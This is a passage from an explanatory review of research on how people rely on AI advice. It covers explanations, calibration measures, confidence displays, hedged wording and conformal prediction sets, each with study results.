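| Overall verdict with reasons | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with reasons | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Explanations significantly improved decisions, but mainly because people followed the AI more. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly, so people who accepted every verdict would have done better than all four groups. Averaged over both ways of showing the verdicts, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70% to 75%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 60% to 62%. The second increase could be due to chance, and the difference between the two increases wasn't established either. The results therefore don't prove that the explanations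 were purely persuasive, but they aren't good evidence that the explanations helped people spot mistakes.

The separate verdicts were more clearly persuasive. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the photo and specification verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right, but people treated it as if it were. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 63% to 75%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so one was hardly an independent check on the other. People may have ignored the disagreements because they saw no explanation on the screen of what a disagreement meant and got no feedback from which to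 learn it.

### Can people check what a language model writes?

Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked, whether or not those reasons led to the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. Participants received no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

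| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Questions answered correctly | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

(The last row is the average for questions with right and wrong chatbot answers.)

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as the persuasion account predicts. Sources helped people tell the two apart, as they followed right answers more often and wrong answers less often, but they still did little better than chance. The questions were deliberately misleading, and without explanations or sources people followed wrong answers more often than right ones.

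Sources allow people to check an answer, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. People spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source. Those who clicked may also have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. Links could also reassure people without good reason. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although they followed the chatbot less.

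Some explanations were much easier to check because they contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot wrongly claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People followed 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned them, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubt the answers. But the result fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them, because readers could spot these errors without special knowledge or another website. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could point out such contradictions themselves, which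 would also help readers who don't check.

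## How can uncertainty be shown so that people read it correctly?

People read a confidence display correctly when they understand what it measures. The display must also match how often the model is right, or it will mislead even people who read it correctly. But readers often disagree about what "85% confident" refers to, and the wording of a chatbot's answer is often a poor guide to its accuracy.

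### Where does the uncertainty come from?

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the case itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where a language model can't improve on a 50% forecast of heads, however much information it has. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more or better data can reduce it.

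A user who can find out more needs to know why a model is uncertain. Suppose an email filter is 60% confident that a message about a delayed parcel is fraudulent. If couriers and fraudsters send identical messages, the text can't show who sent this one, and training the filter on more emails won't help. But if the message is in Danish and the developers trained the filter mostly on English emails, a colleague who reads Danish may be able to tell at once. The filter's confidence is 60% in both cases, but the user should respond differently.

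What counts as noise also depends on the information available. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes two classes that overlap on one feature but may become separable when a second is added. Similarly, a reader of the parcel message who remembers whether they ordered anything has a second feature that the filter lacks, and can settle a case that looks random from the text alone.

For chatbots, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) links each kind of uncertainty to an action. The chatbot should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and look up the answer or pass the question on when it lacks a fact. The two kinds are hard to separate. The same paper points out that a standard calculation, applied to a single trained model, attributes all the uncertainty to noise even when the model lacks knowledge. *Position* (2025) argues that the two-way split is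 too simple for chatbots because their conversations run over several turns. Users would probably find a plain statement of what is missing, such as "I don't know which airport you mean", more useful than a separate percentage for each kind of uncertainty.

### When is a confidence figure accurate?

In a well-calibrated model, stated confidence matches accuracy, so of 50 answers given at 80% confidence, 40 should be right. If only 30 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. A single wrong answer doesn't show that the 80% figure was mistaken, because 10 of the 50 should be wrong.

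Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a filter labels 50 emails at 80% confidence and 50 at 60%. If 35 labels in the first group and 30 in the second are correct, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 0 percentage points, and the error is 0.05. The formula doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

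A reader who has to choose which emails to check needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A filter that is right on 70% of emails and reports 70% confidence for every one has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which emails it got wrong. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Campagner and colleagues recommend the same measure for people's confidence. The filter that always reports 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A second filter that gets 40 of 50 emails right at 80% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60% is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.62.

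### How do developers obtain a chatbot's confidence?

Unlike an email filter, a chatbot produces text instead of a probability for each label, so developers have to get a confidence figure another way. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the main options. Developers can use the probabilities that the model computes for each word or part of a word, but companies often keep these hidden. They can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree, which takes more computation. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or infer its confidence from hedges such as "probably" in its answer.

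*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these methods on 99 trivia questions, using Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. The confidence that each model stated with its answer separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUC 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek). Agreement between the original answer and three further answers did so less well (0.79 and 0.77), partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original in two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine.

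The stated confidence levels also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When they reworded the request, or asked for the chance of being wrong instead of right, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers, although the answers stayed the same. All these figures are rough because each model made so few errors. Meyer and colleagues also had to correct the scoring of several answers, which raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. Without the correction, some right answers given with high confidence would have looked overconfident.

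Tao and colleagues tested how well models' wording matches their accuracy. They trained a small program on human ratings to turn hedged sentences into numbers, then applied it to the models' answers to short factual questions. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Model | Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
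| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary wording | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Wording after an instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stated number | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary wording | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | Wording after an instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | Stated number | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The instruction to hedge made Sonnet 4's wording much more informative but hardly changed GPT-5's. When the models stated numbers, GPT-5 did fairly well and Sonnet 4 did no better than chance. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, as Sonnet 5's results on the trivia questions suggest. So developers can't assume that a format that works with one model will work with the next.

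Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering, have the same problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive each step sounded with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. Across seven models, most trained to reason, the wording did not reliably match the estimates, and reasoning training did not fix this.

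The three estimates also disagreed. On a set of very hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B had an average internal confidence of 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the method, and answered 11% correctly. The confidence figures describe individual steps, so they needn't equal the accuracy of the final answers. But a user who reads a series of fairly confident steps may well expect the final answer to be more reliable than that.

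### What does each display leave the reader to work out?

| Display | Example | What the reader must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "85% confident" | What the 85% refers to, and whether it is high enough to act on |
| Label | "High confidence" | Where the line between high and low lies |
| Hedged wording | "I think the usual dose is 100 mg" | How much doubt "I think" expresses, or whether it is only a manner of speaking |
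| Highlighted passage | Dark red behind "100 mg" | Whether the colour marks a doubtful fact or an unusual choice of word, and whether the rest is safe |
| Abstention | "I can't answer that" | Whether the model lacks the information, the question is unclear or the system isn't allowed to answer |

A label such as "high confidence" is quick to read, but whoever defines it makes part of the decision for the reader. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a person should accept advice only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. That person can't tell from the label whether the advice meets this threshold, and someone with more to lose would need a higher one.

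Highlighting seems to solve a different problem, which is that a long answer can be right in one place and wrong in another. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested highlighting with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same written answers from a chatbot, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded in darker red the lower the probability the model had assigned them.

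Shaded words made people agree with the chatbot more often, and scores for each step made them check other sources less, whereas a warning should reduce agreement and increase checking. Perhaps people took the unshaded text as approved, or felt that the scores made checking unnecessary. The single score didn't increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. The shading came from word probabilities and the scores from numbers that the model generated as text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Word probabilities are also a doubtful basis for a warning, since a word can be improbable because there are several good ways to say the same thing.

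Highlighting single words also misses inconsistencies between statements. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in long chatbot answers. One participant noticed that the text dated an observation to 1054 but the first detection to 1968, although either date could look fine alone. The researchers then built a system that ranks doubtful passages and gives the reader background and possible next steps for each. In a test with 18 people, the system made checking more efficient and less demanding than plain confidence cues did.

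Abstention looks like the clearest signal of all, but people can misread even that. Tao and colleagues told raters to give a confidence of 0 to any sentence that declined to answer, and some gave 100. They may have been careless, or they may have rated how firmly the sentence declined. Abstaining also withholds a best guess that the reader might have been able to check. (A prediction set avoids this by listing several possible answers.)

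### What do people think "85% confident" means?

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in three studies in *When Should I Trust This?*, separate from Warren's fact-checking experiment. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with confidence shown in different ways.

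All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and several said they would use this to decide how much to check. But they read the percentage in at least four ways, and several switched between readings within one interview. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 statements about a medicine and reports 85% confidence.

| Reading of "85%" | What the reader would believe | What the reader might do |
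|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | Out of 100 answers with this score, about 85 are right | Check the answer if a mistake would be serious |
| Share of the answer that is right | 17 of the 20 statements are true | Look for the three false ones |
| Share of the answer that comes from the source | 17 of the 20 statements match the cited page | Ask whether the page is reliable |
| Sign that checking has been done | The chatbot has already verified the answer | Nothing |

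The last reading is the most dangerous because it leads people to take a warning as reassurance. One participant said that if the chatbot was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified", so there was no need to check again.

The second study was a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Most (79%) thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. Almost 95% said they checked answers some of the time, typically by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Although most respondents wanted to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, asking it how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

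In the third study, 5,151 American adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence label under the answer, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or icons together with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

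The indicators changed first impressions only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right and wrong answers happened to receive the same two averages, so people were also poor at noticing mistakes themselves. Labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages (standardised differences of 0.13 and 0.16), but no indicator changed trust significantly compared with showing no indicator.

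Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect (a standardised difference of 1.9). This is to be expected, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of whether it is right. Trust fell by 1.4 points after a wrong answer but rose by only 0.5 after a right one. It also fell further, on average, when the chatbot had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues see this as a reason to make indicators cautious, but people who saw high confidence may have started with more trust to lose.

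The experiment measured participants' perceptions without asking them to act on an answer, so they had little reason to study the indicator. Each participant saw only one screenshot, and high and low confidence appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. The results therefore show how people react to an unfamiliar indicator, but people who used a well-calibrated one for weeks might learn how much to trust it.

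### How do people judge an answer with no indicator?

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence figure, so readers have to judge their reliability from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Each person judged answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, and saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

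People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the answers were right. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey. People who thought they knew a subject well were not significantly better at judging the answers.

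The overestimate may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high even if they had read the explanations well. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants failed to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the two could be distinguished by the models' own confidence on the same questions.

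In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they varied in length. People's estimates of the chance that an answer was right rose with the stated certainty, as they should. They also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty). People seem to have treated a longer explanation as a sign of a more reliable answer.

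Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements in which it happened to match. In these, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but it is a simulation. No readers used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout, so nobody knows whether they would have kept paying attention to the hedges.

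### Words or numbers?

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that chatbots should imitate, to some degree, how people express doubt, because readers find this intuitive. But people interpret expressions of doubt differently. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. They collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences, and only 1,622 had at least three ratings within the range the researchers considered valid. Some of the discarded ratings were probably careless, but the researchers also describe judgements of hedges as inherently subjective.

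Models may also use expressions of likelihood differently from people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected numerical meanings for 115 expressions from earlier studies, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then fitted a value to each expression as GPT-4o used it, based on whether the answers containing it were right. "Almost certain" was 0.92 for people and 0.68 for GPT-4o, and "very likely" was 0.85 and 0.36.

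The exact figures for GPT-4o deserve little weight. They come from one set of science questions, and "likely" came out at zero, which can't be a sensible general value. "Can" and "very likely" also received the same value. Even so, a reader who gives "very likely" its ordinary meaning will be overconfident if the model uses the phrase for answers that are often wrong, and can't detect the mismatch from the sentence alone.

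Words work well enough when the reader only needs to know which answers to check first. People in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues put "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" in the right order. A number is better when the reader has to weigh the chance of a mistake against its consequences. Developers can also test a number directly against the model's accuracy, whereas they must first decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because these seemed more exact, although some found percentages vague without an explanation of what they measured.

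A sensible display would use both words and a number, and explain what the number means. An email filter might show: "Probably fraudulent. When the filter gives this rating, it is right about 80 times out of 100." The second sentence makes clear that the number doesn't mean 80% of the email is fraudulent, and it doesn't suggest that anyone has checked this message. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining confidence scores in a similar way, but their experiment didn't test such an explanation. The developer would also need to measure how often the filter is right at that rating, using emails like the ones its users receive.

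## Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

Showing uncertainty often changes how people use a model. But it improves their decisions only if the display separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones and people have a better option than following the model when its answer is doubtful.

### When do confidence scores help?

A confidence score can help people judge when to rely on a model without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Those who saw this score relied on the model more when its confidence was higher, even when they had to choose whether to hand over the decision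 without seeing the model's answer. But their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see the score.

Showing confidence scores may not improve decisions, even when the reader uses them sensibly. Suppose an email filter labels 70 of 100 emails with high confidence and gets 64 of them right, and labels the other 30 with low confidence and gets 16 right. A reader accepts the high-confidence labels and judges the other 30 emails alone. If the reader gets 24 of those right, the total is 88, eight more than the filter alone. But if the low-confidence emails are also hard for the reader, who gets only 16 right, the total is 80, the same as accepting every label.

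The income experiment made this kind of overlap likely. Next to each fact about a person, such as age or occupation, participants saw how many out of ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000. The researchers had calculated these figures from the model's training data, so participants had little to add where the model was unsure. The study was also small enough that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

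*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much the quality of confidence scores matters. In the experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person did this 100 times and learned the right colour each time. Each worked with one of five AIs, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly).

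| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

An AI that was right 55% of the time and had useful confidence scores helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time but had useless scores. This is possible because, if the scores reveal which 55 of 100 answers are right, a person can accept those and decide alone on the other 45. Someone who is right 57% of the time would get about 26 of the 45 right, for a total of 81. With useless scores, the same person can do little better than always follow the more accurate AI and get 66 right.

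Li and Steyvers also show mathematically that good uncertainty scores do not help someone who can only guess. That person should always follow the AI, however uncertain its answer, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

The largest gains required almost perfect scores. With scores at an AUC of 0.76, people did only two points better than with useless scores. Steyvers and colleagues measured about the same AUC for older chatbots' internal confidence. Participants also had 100 rounds of feedback to learn what the scores meant. Most studies offer much less practice, which may be one reason Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear difference between experiments with and without confidence scores.

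### How do developers build a prediction set?

A prediction set lists several possible answers instead of one. The usual way to build it is *conformal prediction*, which works with any model that gives a probability for each answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Suppose a filter sorts emails into five types, and its developers want the set to contain the right type 90% of the time. They take 99 emails of known type that they did not use in training.

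1. They give each of the 99 emails a score, which is one minus the probability that the filter gave to the right type. If an email is an invoice and the filter gave "invoice" a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the filter thought the right answer unlikely.
2. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new email, they calculate one minus the probability of every type and list all types that score 0.85 or less. These are the types with a probability of at least 0.15.

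| New email | Fraud | Invoice | Newsletter | Work | Personal | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Invoice |
| Parcel fee | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Fraud, invoice |
| Unknown supplier | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Fraud, invoice |

In general, with $n$ held-out cases and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score at position

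$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

This works because, if the new email comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, its score for the right type is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the right type 90% of the time. This holds even if the filter's probabilities are inaccurate, though the sets will then be longer.

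### What does the guarantee cover?

The 90% is an average over many emails and does not apply to each one. Suppose 80 of 100 emails are routine and 20 are unusual, and the sets contain the right type for 78 of the routine emails and 12 of the unusual ones. The developers have met their target, but someone reading an unusual email has a set that contains the right type only 60% of the time.

Hullman and colleagues note that even some researchers describe prediction sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which this method can't provide. No method can guarantee the 90% target rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data. Developers can aim for the target rate within chosen groups, such as emails in each language, but this requires more held-out cases.

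The guarantee is also an average over possible choices of held-out emails, so with only 99 of them, a particular filter's sets could easily contain the right type 87% or 93% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if new emails differ from the held-out ones, for instance because fraudsters have changed their tactics.

### Do people decide better with a set?

The best evidence that showing uncertainty can improve decisions comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to, such as a company or a politician. The emotion task had 10 possible answers, and the other two had 20 each.

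For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw a list of the model's three most likely answers and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers built the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the lists did, and told participants how often that was. They did not say which answer the model gave the highest probability. Participants learned the right answer after each decision. The table gives the differences in accuracy as standardised effects, where 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

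| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Average size of set | List of three compared with no help | Set compared with no help | Set compared with list of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

On all three tasks, people were more accurate with sets than with lists or no help. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists. When the researchers repeated this task with slightly longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy was 56.9%. The sets did not consistently save time.

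Most of the benefit seems to have come from sets with a single answer. These showed people when the model was confident and what its best guess was, while a list of three in no particular order showed neither. A single answer with a confidence score might have helped as much, but the experiment did not test this. On emotions and names, people with sets also did worse than the model alone, so they would have scored higher by copying its top answer if they had known it.

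The experiment also supports the idea that people and models often struggle with the same cases. People without help were less accurate on cases where the model produced longer sets. Where the model was bad at recognising a type of object, such as bandages or batteries, people shown its sets tended to do worse than people without help.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compares prediction sets with confidence scores. The researchers asked 600 people to label 16 photos each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help, and each of the others saw one type of advice: the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidence, or a prediction set ranked by likelihood but without numbers. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 photos with effects such as blur or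 artificial snow, which made the model much less accurate.

Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with a set. But these averages depend on the mix of photos, because no display did best on every kind.

| Photos | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard for the model, shorter sets (about 8 answers) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
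| Distorted, easy for the model | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard for the model, shorter sets (about 30 answers) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard for the model, longer sets (about 91 answers) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Compared with showing the model's top answers, showing prediction sets helped most where those answers were usually wrong. On the distorted photos with the longest sets, the top ten answers included the right label only 20% of the time, while the sets included it 90% of the time. Yet people with no help were right on 52.2% of these photos, slightly more than people with sets and far more than people with ten answers. Sets of 91 labels were no better than no list, and the shorter displays misled people.

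The guarantee no longer applied because the distorted photos did not resemble the held-out ones. The sets still contained the right label about as often as intended, partly because they became so long and partly because of which photos the researchers selected. Other changes in the data could make sets unreliable without making them longer, so people would have no warning.

### Which answer in the set is likeliest?

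A prediction set doesn't show how likely each of its members is, which Hullman and colleagues see as a basic weakness. In the email example, the parcel fee and the unknown supplier both produce the set "fraud, invoice", even though the filter gives fraud a probability of 0.48 in one case and 0.80 in the other. Someone deciding whether to pay could use a reliable probability to weigh the chance of fraud against the cost of ignoring a real invoice. If they see only the set, they have to find their own way of choosing.

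How useful a set is therefore depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated decision-makers, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Suppose one method produces sets of five answers that contain the right one 95% of the time, and another produces sets of two that contain it 80% of the time. The expert would be right 95% of the time with the larger sets and 80% with the smaller ones, while the guesser would be right 19% and 40% of the time. Real users fall in between, so developers can't choose how often sets should contain the right answer without testing people like those who will use the system.

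One argument for sets is that their guarantee holds even when the neural network's probabilities are unreliable, as they often are. Developers could also show a set alongside probabilities they have checked. This would answer much of the objection, but neither experiment tested the combination.

Another proposal is to let people choose only from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people chose more accurately under this restriction than when they could pick any of 16 labels. The restriction stops people from rejecting a good set, but it forces an error whenever the set lacks the right answer, even for someone who would have found it alone. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites later work that analyses this harm. It also cites a greedy algorithm, which builds a set by making the best available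 choice at each step. The algorithm's sets improved people's accuracy more than standard sets did. People's accuracy can therefore depend on how developers choose the answers in a set, as well as on how often the set contains the right one.

### What happens when a chatbot hedges?

Hedging makes people follow a chatbot less, which helps when its answer is wrong and can hurt when it is right. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer. Participants could use any source, including the web, and some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

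People with no AI were right 74.2% of the time, because almost all of them searched the web. With unhedged AI answers, few people searched and accuracy fell to 63.9%. Accuracy was 72.8% with first-person hedges, significantly higher than with unhedged answers, and 67.9% with general hedges, which was not significantly higher. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future.

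The researchers had placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges worked as a general reminder to be careful. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

| Type of hedge | AI right: people's accuracy without and with the hedge | AI wrong: people's accuracy without and with the hedge |
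|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| General | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

With the general hedge, people's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and rose by about 15 when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose slightly because the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI had been right on 80% of questions and the effects had stayed the same, randomly placed general hedges would have lowered people's accuracy by about six points, and first-person hedges by less than one. These estimates are rough, but a result from a deliberately unreliable AI may not apply to a good one. A chatbot that hedges mainly when it is wrong should produce better results than either estimate.

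People's reliance on an answer also depends on how strongly it is hedged. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's". If a chatbot uses "I'm not sure, maybe it's" for answers that are right 60% of the time, its users will reject many correct answers. The participants who saw medical answers reacted much less strongly to hedging and still agreed with over 70% of the hedged answers, but that figure includes people who reached the same answer through their own research.

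In the medical study, Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges why the AI used them. Most (102) understood that the AI couldn't answer the question properly, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought that the company was avoiding liability or trying to make the AI seem more human, and people who believe this have less reason to check the answer.

Highlighting could be more precise than a hedge, because it marks only the doubtful part of an answer. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one on computer code and one on search results, whose findings were encouraging, particularly when the highlighting reflected real uncertainty. In the later medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, however, shading improbable words made people agree with the chatbot more often. One possible reason is that an improbable word is more likely to be a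 mistake in code than in ordinary prose.

### Does it help to explain the uncertainty?

Adding explanations to a measure of uncertainty has not yet produced a clear benefit. Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw both explanations and confidence scores made no better decisions than people who saw only the scores. In the income study by Zhang and colleagues, explanations of single predictions did not noticeably change whether people relied on the model in the right cases. But these explanations covered the model's answers, not the reasons for its uncertainty.

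Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested an explanation of the uncertainty itself. They asked 196 people to imagine buying software to read handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures for the models on offer. The other also saw a map for each of two models, with a point for every image and colours showing where the model was certain, beside examples of "certain" and "uncertain" digits.

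People who saw the maps were no more satisfied with the explanation and did not trust it more. They seemed to mistrust it slightly more. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the usual limit of 0.05. Several participants found the background colours confusing.

The maps did affect which model people trusted. The models were equally accurate, but people preferred the one with fewer uncertain points. Its examples also made more sense, because it was uncertain about badly written digits while the other model was uncertain about clear ones. When asked why they preferred a model, 36 people mentioned the number of uncertain points and 29 mentioned the examples. Judging by the examples is reasonable, but judging by the number of points rewards a model that understates its uncertainty. Participants only rated the models and never used them to read a digit,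 so the study can't show whether the maps would improve decisions.

An explanation of uncertainty may be more useful if it gives the reader something to do. For example, Mei and colleagues' U-Lens system suggests next steps for each doubtful passage. A clerk who learns that the software can't tell a 1 from a 7 on a particular form can look at the form, but a buyer looking at a map of uncertain digits has no comparable next step.

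## What must a system offer for a user to be able to intervene?

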